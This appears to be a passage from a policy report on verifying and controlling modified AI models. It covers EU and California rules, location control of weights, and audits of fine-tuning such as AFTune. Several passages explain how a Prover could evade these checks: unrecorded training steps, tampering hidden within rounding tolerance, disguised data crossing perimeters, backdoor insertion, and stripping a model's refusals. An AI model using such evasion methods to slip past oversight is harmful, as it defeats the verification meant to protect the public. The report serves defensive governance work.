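The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, relies first on what modifiers declare. A modifier estimates its own compute, by any method it believes accurate to within 30 per cent. One that reports 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may therefore have used 2.6 × 10²⁴ and passed the one-third threshold. Even a modifier that knows it has passed the threshold may not have to notify anyone, because the duty to notify applies only to models with systemic risk. The 70-billion-weight model and a modification using one third of its compute total 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. The modifier would have to publish its data summary and keep the other documents ready in case the AI Office asked for them.

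The AI Office can also request information and evaluate a model itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the office can demand the weights, the source code and access to the computers that host the model. It can make the provider switch off logging so that the provider does not learn what the evaluators are testing. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has so far mostly preferred to talk to companies and expects to use formal powers when talks fall short.

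Market surveillance collects information from other people. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and a panel of scientific experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. Officials can also search public sites such as Hugging Face.

Declarations and documents are useless against a modifier who hides, since the modifier writes them or leaves them out. The AI Office can request information only once it knows whom to ask. A request might then expose a lie, for instance if a company's chip-rental bills don't match its account. An evaluation can show that a published model behaves differently from the original, but the weights contain no reliable record of how much compute changed them. The most likely way to uncover a breach is a complaint, or a tip from a former employee, followed by a demand for the training logs. A modification above the threshold would take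 about 1.5 million chip-hours, which chip monitoring might well detect, but the Act does not provide for such monitoring.

None of these methods would reveal a modified model that its maker keeps private. In most such cases the maker would not be breaching the rule, because it applies to providers, who are those that place a model on the market. The Commission also counts internal use as placing on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. Someone who privately fine-tunes a model to plan a poisoning would be committing other crimes, but probably not breaking this rule.

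### Proposals for reform

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original developer. These duties could include considering likely modifications in its risk assessment, checking who its fine-tuning customers are, and leaving a safety margin when it tests what the model can do. Several companies already do some of this. The approach suits models that stay on company computers, but Williams and colleagues concede that many of the measures would be impractical for open-weight models. A regulator would also have no direct power over a modifier who got around the measures.

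Williams and colleagues would add duties for modifiers later, if enough harm came to light. Their proposed rule covers anyone who modifies a regulated model and either knowingly changes its safeguards significantly or has other reason to think the risk may have become unacceptable. Modifiers would have to register with an authority and show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had dealt with it. The rule would cover a $6 fine-tuning run that removed a model's refusals. But it relies on modifiers to register themselves, and Williams and colleagues expect some to ignore such duties if they think enforcement is unlikely.

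Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured assessment of whom a modification could harm and how. A modification would count as substantial if it crossed the threshold or if the scan revealed a major risk. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass the scan, but fine-tuning on hate speech, or changing the weights to disable refusals, would make the modifier a provider however little compute it took. They also propose lighter duties than a provider's. Substantial changes would require a risk evaluation before release, and minor ones would require an internal analysis with some documentation.

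This definition better captures what matters, but it is harder to check. Compute use leaves bills and logs, whereas an outsider can dispute a risk assessment only after seeing the data or testing the modified model. To help with checking, Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary register of modified models and a voluntary repository of original ones. Once somebody had found a harmful model, investigators could use the repository to run the same tests on the original and the modified version and see which one introduced the problem. For closed models, though, the repository would create another copy of the weights that has to be kept secure.

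### California's approach

California nearly adopted a different threshold in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, a fine-tuned version of such a model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Other fine-tuned versions and unmodified copies were "covered model derivatives". The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that these derivatives, too, did not cause catastrophic harm. The bill therefore made it clearer than the EU guidelines do who is responsible for small modifications, but it gave the developer no means of finding the copies. The 70-billion-weight model would have been too small for the bill to cover.

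Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, questioning whether a threshold should be based on cost and computation or on a system's risks. California's later law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and it counts a developer's fine-tuning and other material modifications towards the total. It mainly requires developers to be transparent and report incidents, and it reserves the heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

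### Deterrence and liability

A lawyer might object that this is too high a standard for a law. Tax authorities do not see every cash payment, yet most people still pay most of their taxes. A rule on fine-tuning could work the same way if enough potential violators expected to be penalized. If a company thinks it has a one-in-twenty chance of being caught and fined €5 million, hiding a modification has an expected cost of €250,000, which is probably more than the paperwork would cost.

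Liability adds to this pressure and doesn't depend on inspections. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Victims can claim for death, injury, damage to consumer property and lost consumer data, and the directive eases their burden of proof in cases involving machine learning. Hacker and Holweg want courts to give "substantial" the same meaning here as in the AI Act. Under their own test, many small fine-tuners would then be liable as manufacturers. If courts used the Commission's one-third threshold instead, the directive would not cover those people, though ordinary negligence law still would.

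Negligence law covers other harms, such as defamation, and can deal with dangers that no legislator foresaw. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions if it failed to act after learning of them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to treat people who modify language models similarly. Williams and colleagues are more cautious, because a victim would have to show that a developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. They found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, and suspect this is partly because causation is hard to prove.

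The objection is a good one for companies with customers, assets and a reputation to lose, and for harms that money can repair. Fines and compensation may be all the enforcement a government needs for most commercial fine-tuning. But an anonymous person who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model has little reason to fear a fine, and could never compensate the victims of a chemical attack. The threat of having to pay is also weak against states that have promised each other not to modify a model, since no court can reliably make a great power pay.

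## Keeping every copy of a model in verified locations

Authorities cannot fine someone they never find, and a fine does not recover a copied file. Model location control is meant to prevent the copying by confining every copy of a model to a few verified sites. Harack and colleagues state the idea briefly, but much of their report describes components it could use, such as boundaries, keys, licences and neutral buildings.

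### The first copies

A model exists in several copies before anyone announces it. During training, developers regularly save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, so they can restart after a fault. A late checkpoint is almost as good as the finished model. Running the model creates more copies. A model of 1 terabyte (TB), which is 500 billion weights at 16 bits each, needs at least 13 H100 chips to hold it. A company that ran it on 10,000 H100s, with one copy on each group of 128, would have 78 copies running at once.

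The Verifier therefore has to start with the training site, and the boundary must be in place before the run begins. Harack and colleagues would have inspectors check the building against its plans and confirm each piece of equipment and its wiring. After that, monitoring would rely mostly on cameras and sensors. Inspectors would return at random times, at the Verifier's request, or when the operator wanted to replace equipment. Arms-control inspectors have long experience of monitoring buildings, equipment and staff in this way.

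The Verifier also needs to know which files should exist. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example of a rule that would help. Developers would deposit a cryptographic commitment to every checkpoint with an independent body. That body would have a hash of each file but would not know how many copies of it exist.

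### Four digital perimeters

Harack and colleagues describe four ways to build a digital perimeter, a boundary that data cannot cross unnoticed. All four assume that inspectors have checked the hardware inside for other means of communication, that guards control who enters, and that nobody can bring in extra equipment.

An air-gapped site has no connection to any outside network and exchanges no signals with the outside. Couriers carry encrypted files in and out, and the decryption keys travel separately. Cutting the cables is easy, but information can still leave through the radio waves and sound that equipment gives off, or in the memories of staff. The air gap also prevents the Verifier's monitoring equipment from sending readings out. An air-gapped site cannot serve customers over the internet, so it suits storage, testing and fine-tuning better than a commercial service.

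A site with verified network traffic keeps its connection, but all traffic passes through a special hardware gateway at the boundary. The gateway keeps a full record for the Prover and sends the Verifier commitments to that record, so the Verifier can later ask for a check on any part. Each group of chips inside the site can also have its own gateway. Anyone falsifying the record of a departing file would then have to defeat at least two gateways, each with its own secret key.

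A cryptographic boundary uses two keys, one from the Prover and one from the Verifier, to encrypt everything that leaves. Nobody can read the result without both, so extra copies of the encrypted file do no harm as long as the keys and the hardware stay secure. The parties can add a third key and give it to a neutral body.

The last option combines the traffic record with the encryption. The record makes copying hard to hide, and the encryption protects the contents if somebody makes a copy anyway.

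Encryption at the boundary is hard to combine with a commercial service, because customers have to be able to read the answers. The hardware must let answers through unencrypted, so it has to distinguish them from pieces of the model. Harack and colleagues also warn that a Verifier can inspect all the data crossing a perimeter without knowing its full meaning, so a Prover that controls the inside might disguise forbidden data as permitted data. They would therefore add other checks if the parties needed great certainty.

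A location can be verified without the other side knowing where it is. Armed forces will not want to tell a rival where their computers are, so Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides inspect a set of chips and seal it in a standard shipping container. The owner can then take the container anywhere while instruments report that nobody has opened it. If contact is lost for longer than an agreed time, the owner must bring the container back for inspection. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative, partly because the instruments' readings might reveal where the container is.

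### Two keys for one model

Double encryption uses two keys to withhold a finished model until the parties have checked it. Suppose a company in one country, the Prover, has trained a model under an agreement with another country, the Verifier.

1. Before the weights leave the company's hardware, the hardware encrypts them with both keys. Both parties have confirmed in advance that it will use the right ones.
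2. The company sends the encrypted file to a neutral data centre that both parties have verified. Neither can read the file on the way.
3. Protected hardware in that data centre unlocks the file and runs the agreed tests. The Verifier learns the results but never sees the weights.
4. If the model passes, the Verifier gives the company the missing key. The company unlocks its own copy and can start using the model.

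If the results are inconsistent, the Verifier can keep its key until the company has explained them. The company has a strong reason to cooperate, because it cannot use the model it has paid for. For the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier examples, it would have spent nearly $9 million on chips. If the agreement collapsed then, the company would have to train the model again.

By itself, this procedure controls the model only until step 4, because the company then has readable weights and can copy them like any other file. For lasting control, the Verifier must release its key only to particular machines inside a perimeter. Harack and colleagues describe doing this by encrypting the key itself so that only one chosen machine can unlock it. All of this depends on the hardware that does the encrypting, and encryption also slows large transfers.

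### Authorising and transferring copies

Issuing keys to chosen machines is also a way to authorise copies. A company that wants to run its model in a second data centre applies for keys for the machines there, and the Verifier inspects the site before agreeing. The Verifier then has a list of every machine that can open the file.

Licences can make this permission temporary. Under the hardware licensing that Harack and colleagues discuss, a machine works at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence. To renew the licence, the machine has to answer a new challenge with its secret key, so the operator can't stockpile licences. A late renewal request can prompt an inspection. But AI chips often break down, so losing contact with one is poor evidence of cheating.

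Several parties can share the power to issue keys or licences by each holding part of a secret. If five parties must all agree, each has a veto, and losing one part stops all further approvals. If any three of the five are enough, the system survives the loss of two parts, but two objectors can no longer block a copy.

Transferring a model to another institution takes more preparation. The sender may have to provide verifiable information about how it trained and fine-tuned the model. The receiver has to show that it controls its staff, data centres and other computer systems. Once the Verifier has approved the new site, the sender transmits the encrypted weights and, separately, a key that only the receiving machines can use. The receiver then checks the file's hash. Harack and colleagues compare this kind of encryption to a cheaper replacement for armed couriers with a briefcase. Unless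 the sender deletes its own copies, the Verifier now has two sites to watch, and weak security at either one puts the model at risk.

### Showing that a copy is gone

An ordinary delete command often leaves a file's contents on the drive, and a Prover could falsely claim to have wiped them. Cankaya describes a test in which the Verifier fills all of the device's memory with random data, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen positions. Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine that answers everything correctly has no space left for the model. The Verifier also times the answers, because fetching the data from another machine takes longer.

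A 1 TB model would fill about a tenth of the chip memory on 128 H100s. If the machines kept the model and could not respond correctly to queries about that tenth of the memory, 50 random queries would detect this more than 99 per cent of the time.

Cankaya expects the test to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips, and hours for the built-in drives. The engineering company Amodo Design has run early experiments. Nobody seems to have shown that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. Some drives may also have spare capacity that the test doesn't reach.

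Encryption allows an easier kind of deletion. If every stored copy needs two keys to decrypt and the Verifier has never shared its key, it can destroy that key and know that the files are useless, without having to trust the Prover. But neither method covers a readable copy on a machine that the Verifier doesn't know about, so evidence of deletion is only as reliable as the perimeter has been since training began.

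### Confidential computing

Several of these steps require hardware whose operators cannot read the code and data on it. Confidential computing provides this by encrypting both. Each chip also has its own secret key, which it uses to sign a statement of exactly what code it is running. Checking this statement from a distance is called remote attestation. A model's owner can check the statement before sending the key that decrypts the weights.

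A company could use this to run its model in someone else's data centre without letting the operator read the weights. Nvidia built the feature into its Hopper chips, which include the H100. It advertised the next generation, Blackwell, as able to do the same across large groups of chips at close to normal speed.

However, Nvidia did not intend the Hopper version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and a state that controls the building has unlimited physical access. Harack and colleagues would therefore monitor the hardware too. Cankaya would not let an agreement depend on a single supplier's chips, and thinks rival states are unlikely to trust a commercial supplier to resist foreign governments, let alone its own government. Like Harack and colleagues, MIRI warned in 2026 that existing chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states.

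### Binding a model to one device

Some models have to work far from any guarded building, for example in a vehicle or a weapon. For these, Harack and colleagues sketch a way to tie an encrypted model to a single device. The method uses a physical unclonable function, an object whose tiny irregularities serve as a secret key. Altering the object even slightly changes the key.

The manufacturer puts the chip in an enclosure made of such a material. When a technician installs the model, the device encrypts it with the enclosure's key. The technician then blows a set of fuses inside so that nobody can install another model. The device can still run the model, but somebody who copies the stored data gets only an encrypted file. Opening the enclosure should destroy the key.

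If this worked, it would prevent fine-tuning on the device as well as copying, since nobody could load the modified weights. The owner couldn't install a safety correction either. Harack and colleagues don't know whether ordinary wear would change the enclosure's key and disable the device. They also mention a design in which a random pattern built into the hardware scrambles the stored weights and the memory does the computing, so that a readable copy never exists. They think this may be impossible or very impractical for AI models.

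### How long a model takes to leave

A large model takes longer to copy out over a network, which gives the people guarding it some time to respond. A 1-terabyte (TB) model is 8 × 10¹² bits, so copying it over a link of 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) takes about 93 days. At 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s), it takes 2.2 hours.

Scher and Thiergart calculated an illustrative bandwidth limit of 1 Mb/s for each group of 128 H100s, intended to stop separate groups from training a model together. They found that loading a model with 405 billion weights through such a link would take about 75 days, and they would allow occasional faster connections for these transfers. They compare this with Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 proposal to limit uploads from a whole data centre so that stealing a model would take too long.

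Limits like these are possible because text takes up little space. Scher and Thiergart estimate from published figures for the same model that 128 H100s generate answers at about 17 kilobytes per second, or 0.14 Mb/s. At that rate, a site with 10,000 H100s needs 10.6 Mb/s for its answers, and one with 100,000 needs 106 Mb/s. Anyone who could use the larger site's whole allowance could remove a 1 TB model in 21 hours. A limit on the whole building therefore provides less protection as the service grows. Separate limits for each group of chips would slow a thief who had broken into a few groups, but not an operator who controlled all of them. Images and video need far more bandwidth than text, so a site that produces them would need a looser limit.

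| What leaves the site | Size | At 1 Mb/s | At 10.6 Mb/s | At 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 500 billion weights | 1 TB | 93 days | 8.7 days | 2.2 hours |
| The same model, rounded to 4 bits | 250 GB | 23 days | 2.2 days | 33 minutes |
| Model with 70 billion weights | 140 GB | 13 days | 29 hours | 19 minutes |
| A billion tokens of answers | 2.1 GB | 4.7 hours | 27 minutes | 17 seconds |
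| Adapter for the 70-billion-weight model | 0.55 GB | 73 minutes | 7 minutes | 4 seconds |

The Verifier should base the limit on the smallest useful version of the model. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief able to do some retraining might need only about 1 bit per weight. Stealing the model would then take about six days instead of 93. An adapter is so small that a limit barely delays its theft, so this method does little to protect a secret modification of a model that is already public.

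Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. It expected to lower these limits until it would be very difficult for a thief to remove a model before being detected, but it did not say what the limits were. A company can adopt such a limit on its own to stop thieves, but a Verifier would also need assurance that the company couldn't secretly raise it.

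### Copying a model through its outputs

Customers can also distil a model from the answers they receive. In the earlier example, a billion tokens of worked solutions were enough to pass on much of an improved model's new ability. These solutions take up about 2 gigabytes and could leave over a 1 Mb/s link in under five hours. No perimeter would flag them, because they are the service's intended output.

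Distillation usually copies only some of a model's abilities. A model trained on another model's solutions to chemistry problems may get better at chemistry without acquiring the original's skill at programming. Harack and colleagues say that nobody knows how powerful distillation could become. A check on the second model's training might not reveal it, since the developer can use standard methods and an ordinary amount of compute. Tracing the data back to its source would mean tracking everything that all large models produce, a task they call "gargantuan and probably infeasible". They think it is more practical to assume that developers will use distillation and to adjust the rules accordingly.

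Controlling the weights still makes this kind of copying harder. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can refuse dangerous questions, look for customers who collect answers in bulk and close their accounts. If the refusals work, customers cannot collect answers about nerve agents to train another model on. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals and generate as many answers as they like.

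### How secure the sites need to be

RAND's 2024 study defined five levels of security for model weights, based on the kind of attacker each level could stop. In ascending order, the attackers were amateurs, professional hackers looking for easy targets, criminal groups and insiders, leading state agencies in routine operations, and those same agencies in top-priority operations. Scher and Thiergart report that a top-priority operation might involve 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

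An agreement between great powers would need about the highest level of security. Unlike ordinary security, it would also have to guard against the site's owner, who may want to break the rules. The owner employs the guards, knows the building and may have its government's help. Scher and Thiergart therefore think states might have to build the security together.

In 2025 Harack and colleagues wrote that nobody believed any civilian AI data centre could withstand serious attacks by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and that achieving such security would take years of intense effort. MIRI was still cautious in 2026, describing the monitoring of every copy as a difficult task that "may nevertheless be doable" if developers can secure the weights in a few data centres. Cankaya assumes that a state will distrust any chip it did not make itself, even after inspecting it. Attackers may also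 improve. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that a top-priority operation might one day use 100,000 AI systems, each at least as capable as a human expert, instead of 1,000 people.

A regulator dealing with companies in its own country has an easier job. Companies are generally less willing than states to break the law and have fewer resources to do so, and their employees can report them. The regulator could begin with inspections, traffic records, bandwidth limits and the confidential computing that chips already offer, which would probably give it useful control over a model that has never left its developer. States that distrust each other would still need neutral data centres and much better hardware security.

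### Why MIRI's researchers want to start early

Scher and Thiergart list strong security for weights among the measures that need work well in advance. Good security takes years to build, and a leak in the meantime can't be reversed. They also write that it "may be the only chance to monitor inference". The Verifier has to know of every running copy, and the main alternative to confining the weights is to restrict what nearly every AI chip in the world can run. Scher and Thiergart expect such restrictions to increase confidence without giving a strong guarantee, because some chips would probably escape them.

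The argument is convincing for a powerful model that only its developer holds. "Only chance" may be a little strong, since Scher and Thiergart themselves discuss other methods. They rate whistleblower protections and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year. An engineer who knows about an undeclared copy could reveal it even if every technical check had missed it, though no government can count on such a person coming forward.

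### Checking data centres that already exist

Replacing the world's AI chips with more trustworthy ones would take years. Cankaya instead proposes adding monitoring equipment to existing data centres, using parts that are mostly on sale already, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

Technicians divide the AI computers into groups and place a device called a network tap on each group's link to the outside. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, sends the tap a copy of the traffic. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the Verifier. A second splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything the tap sends, so the Prover can recompute the hashes and check that nothing else is getting out. The splitters have no computing parts that anyone could reprogram, and inspectors from both sides can examine them under a microscope.

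Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random. The Prover feeds the matching traffic into a small air-gapped set of computers in the same building. The Prover, the Verifier and a third party each supply at least one computer that they trust. Each computer repeats the original work and compares the result with the recorded traffic. The computers release a finding only if they agree. The same records could help prove how a developer fine-tuned a model.

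The work that a group of chips was doing should explain almost all the traffic leaving it. Copying a model out would create a very large outflow that no customer's request could explain. Suppose the Verifier checks a randomly chosen one in every thousand seconds of traffic, on average. A 1 TB model takes 8,000 seconds to leave at 1 Gb/s, so the chance that none of those seconds is checked is about 0.03 per cent.

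By then the model has gone, so Cankaya relies on deterrence, because a state that wants to cheat in secret has to succeed every time. This should work on a state that wants the agreement to last, but it offers less protection against a thief or a state that is about to leave the agreement anyway. Encrypting the weights at the boundary would help in those cases. A mismatch can also come from a hardware fault, so the parties need an agreed way to investigate one before anyone makes an accusation.

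Cankaya wants the equipment, which is still a draft design, to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to deploy. Engineers have not yet built a complete version or tested one against attacks, and they still need to find out what traffic flows in and out of AI data centres.

### Who holds the sites

A state can seize any building on its territory, even if an agreement forbids it. It can also control who enters and study the signals the building emits. Each side would therefore prefer to have important sites on its own territory. Harack and colleagues suggest neutral data centres as a compromise. A third country or an international body would run the site, both sides would monitor it, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory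 if it feared an attack. They write that construction could begin immediately, but that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution.

These centres are proposed mainly for checking models, but they could also hold models permanently. The tests could then run where the model is stored, and the Verifier would have fewer sites to watch and more reason to trust them. But the owner would have to leave valuable weights in a foreign country. States might accept that for a jointly funded scientific model, but would be unlikely to accept it for one that helps run their air defences.

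The choice of site also affects what a state loses if it leaves the agreement. If the site is at home and the state controls the keys or licences, the state keeps the use of its models. If the Verifier issues the keys or licences, the state may lose the use of its models and hardware until it can break the locks. If the models and chips are in a neutral country, the state may have to leave them behind. Harack and colleagues see some merit in making a state lose something by leaving, because this makes each side's promise more believable. They suggest that rivals could move computing power to neutral ground gradually and at the same pace. But a Verifier that can withhold a licence could also do so in an unrelated trade dispute. And a state that leaves still has its engineers and their methods, so it can train a replacement model if it has enough chips and data.

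Harack and colleagues argue that their system avoids centralising power because the Prover keeps control of its own hardware and data, and several neutral centres could share the checking. That is a fair answer to worries about who does the verifying, but it doesn't settle who can use the models. If only a few sites hold the weights, their owners decide who has access, at what price and for what kind of research. Other countries would have to rely on a remote service, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that a country might consider it dangerous to build public services on access that another state could cut off. An agreement could guarantee access and let outside researchers fine-tune a model on site, but somebody would still have to approve their work, whereas users of an open-weight model need no approval.

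## Proving how a controlled model was fine-tuned

If a model is confined to verified sites, its owner can still fine-tune it there for a forbidden purpose, but the Verifier knows which chips could have done the work and can demand their records. Researchers have studied for several years what those records should contain and how to check them without repeating the whole run.

### Plans, transcripts and proofs

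Researchers first checked training records to settle who owned a model. Under a 2021 scheme called proof of learning, the owner saved checkpoints during training, and a Verifier reran the training between some checkpoints to see whether one led to the next. Others soon found ways to fake the records. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asked how governments could use such records to enforce rules on large training runs and how countries could check one another. Shavit defined the problem of proving that a training record is true but did not solve it.

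Harack and colleagues build on that work by defining three terms. A training plan contains everything needed to produce a model: the data, the algorithm, the settings and the starting weights, which in fine-tuning are those of the existing model. A training transcript is the complete record of the run, including successive versions of the weights. A proof of training is evidence that a particular model came from a particular transcript.

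Before a run, the Verifier can read the plan and reject it if, for example, it includes banned data or uses too much computing power. During the run, the Prover commits to its records, and the Verifier can test intermediate versions of the model. Afterwards, the Verifier checks the transcript and tests the finished model. By then a forbidden model may already exist, but if it is inside a guarded site, the Verifier may still be able to stop it from leaving.

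Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for low-compute ways to catch a Prover who trains on one dataset and declares another. A government that repeated every training run would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Their main experiments used GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights. They found that a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than fresh text, and that this advantage fades as training continues. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the text declared for that part of the run, the Prover probably trained on something else. Testing 1 per cent of the data this way, along with a check on its order, took about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the training.

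This method works less well for the small additions that matter in fine-tuning. The Verifier cannot test for text that the Prover never mentions. Repeating part of the run would reveal the extra training, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition in a few places would go undetected. Their checkpoints were about 490 million tokens apart. The small fine-tuning run in the earlier examples uses 10 million tokens, or 2 per cent of that interval, and the smallest addition they tested was 5 per cent. The Verifier also has to see the Prover's data, code and weights. The method does not suit reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data during training, though a variant might work for online learning if new data arrive in large batches.

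### An audit designed for fine-tuning

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, a system for cases where a customer pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model on the customer's data but never receives the weights. The company might skip half the training to save money, start from a cheaper model, or insert a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase). The customer is the Verifier and the company is the Prover.

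The Verifier starts with four things:

- a trusted hash h₀ = H(θ₀) of the starting weights θ₀
- a dataset D
- the settings, such as how far each step may move the weights
- the number of steps, T

The Prover claims that T training steps on D, with those settings, turned θ₀ into the final weights θ_T. At each step t, the computer uses a batch of examples to calculate θₜ₊₁ from θₜ, and updates some running averages that it needs for the next step. The claim is therefore a chain of T smaller claims, each of which the Verifier could check separately.

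The company publishes h₀ before it signs any fine-tuning contract, so it cannot tamper with the starting model to target a particular customer. The customer hashes the dataset. The check runs on the company's premises, in a processor with confidential computing, to keep the weights secret. The test machine had only 16 gigabytes of protected memory, which an 8-billion-weight model would fill with its weights alone, so Jin and colleagues divide the run into blocks. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and one block might cover four neighbouring layers for eight steps.

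1. During training, the company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block. These include the results passed between layers, the corrections passed back, and the weights at the block's start and end. It sends the customer a hash of each.
2. After training, the customer chooses some blocks to check. The company has already committed to its records and could not have known which blocks the customer would choose.
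3. The protected processor loads a chosen block, confirms that the saved numbers match the hashes, and repeats the calculation. It compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences, and reports only the outcome to the customer.

A verifier can rely on hashes that the suspected company calculated because the numbers entering one block must equal the numbers leaving its neighbours. The blocks therefore form a chain back to the published starting weights and the customer's own data. A company that cheats has to break the chain somewhere, and checking the block where it does so exposes the break.

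### What the audit costs and catches

Jin and colleagues tested AFTune on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and on two image models. For the language models, keeping the records slowed full fine-tuning by 11 to 36 per cent, depending on the size of the blocks, and adapter training by 13 to 17 per cent. In one configuration, fine-tuning the Llama model on 2,048 examples took 76 seconds instead of 63, a slowdown of 21 per cent, and produced 146 gigabytes of records. These figures are for a simple training method. With AdamW, a more common method that keeps more running averages, the slowdown rose to 33 per cent and the records grew to 207 gigabytes.

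That Llama run has 128 blocks. Preparing and checking each one takes about a minute, so a single protected processor would need more than two hours for all of them, or seven or eight minutes for seven. Several processors can share the work, and the checking itself doesn't occupy the AI chips.

The table gives the calculated chances of catching different kinds of cheating in that run.

| What the company does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
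|---|---|---|
| Skips half the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replaces every layer at one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
| Swaps 10% of the training examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Swaps 10% of the training examples | 10%, only blocks that take in data | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

The 97.8 per cent is less impressive than it looks because the 10 per cent seems to be a share of all 128 blocks. Only 16 of those take in data, so the customer would be checking about 13 of the 16. The main weakness, shown in the last row, is that if the tampering affects only one block, the chance of catching it is no better than the share of blocks checked. When the customer checks an altered block, the tampering is easy to see. Jin and colleagues carried out two published backdoor attacks, each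 altering four layers, and both produced large deviations in the affected blocks.

### How many steps to check

If a fraction f of the steps in a long run is false and the Verifier checks n steps at random, the chance of missing every false one is about (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1 per cent of steps false and 300 checks, the chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, as in the earlier example of training records. The length of the run hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a run of 3 million steps as for one of 30,000.

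A Prover that knows this will put the violation into as few steps as possible. Suppose it declares a run of 30,000 steps and secretly uses some of them to train on 10,000 forbidden examples, 16 per step. That makes 625 false steps, and 300 random checks would miss them all only about 0.2 per cent of the time. But the Prover could instead pause after step 500, do all the forbidden training without recording it, and continue from the changed weights. Only one recorded step would then be false, and the same 300 checks would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

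That step would probably change the weights much more than its neighbours did, which gives the Verifier a reason to check it. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tests this kind of targeting. In its scheme, the provider logs how well the model predicts the text at each step and how far the weights move, then seals the log. The auditor samples some steps from the most unusual ones and the rest from the whole run. In tests on a 7-billion-weight model, the unusual group included 9 of the 15 steps in which the experimenters had changed the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update.

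In two tests with changed learning rates on a smaller model, targeting cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent. In a test with skipped updates, it lengthened the audit by 38 per cent. Xia and colleagues set the sample sizes knowing where the false steps were, information a real auditor would not have. A dishonest provider can also enter ordinary-looking numbers in the log, and the auditor will discover this only by checking the right step. Targeting is therefore a useful addition to random checks, but it can't replace them.

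Checking one step may also mean repeating several. If the provider saves its full state every 20 steps, an auditor who wants to check step 57 has to load the state saved after step 40 and repeat 17 steps.

Other designs also commit first and sample later. *OVIG* (2026) records the commitments on a blockchain and draws the parts to check after training. *Training Witnesses* (2026) commits to every step and challenges some of them. Online learning makes this harder because the training may never end. If the Verifier checks during the run, the Prover can see how often it checks, and perhaps where, and adjust its cheating to match. Jin and colleagues suggest changing the sampling strategy often. A regulator could also treat each week's updates as a separate run and check them at the end of the week.

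### Rounding errors

Repeating a calculation does not always give exactly the same weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs or between types of chip. Later steps can enlarge these tiny differences. An honest Prover could therefore fail a check that required the hashes to match.

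One solution is to accept results within a small tolerance. Jin and colleagues measured the rounding differences in honest training, then looked for the smallest change to the weights that would plant a backdoor or make the model give a chosen wrong answer. The harmful changes were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences. This is good evidence that the check would catch tampering done all at once. However, a Prover might make a tiny change in every block, each within the tolerance, so that the changes add up over a long run.

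Exact repetition would remove that opportunity. In 2025, Harack and colleagues thought that highly reproducible training might not yet be possible on leading AI hardware. By November 2026, Xia and colleagues had repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every bit, using software that makes the arithmetic repeatable. They also describe Hawkeye, a system that exactly reproduces an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, which could eventually let a Verifier check a run without owning the same chips. Exact repetition works for fine-tuning models of moderate size, but it is harder for a run spread over thousands of chips, because some will fail along the way.

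### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a Prover show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers. The Prover rewrites the calculation as a large set of equations and produces a short file that it could not feasibly have made if any equation were false. The proof can cover every operation, so the Verifier doesn't have to trust a chip maker or rely on sampling.

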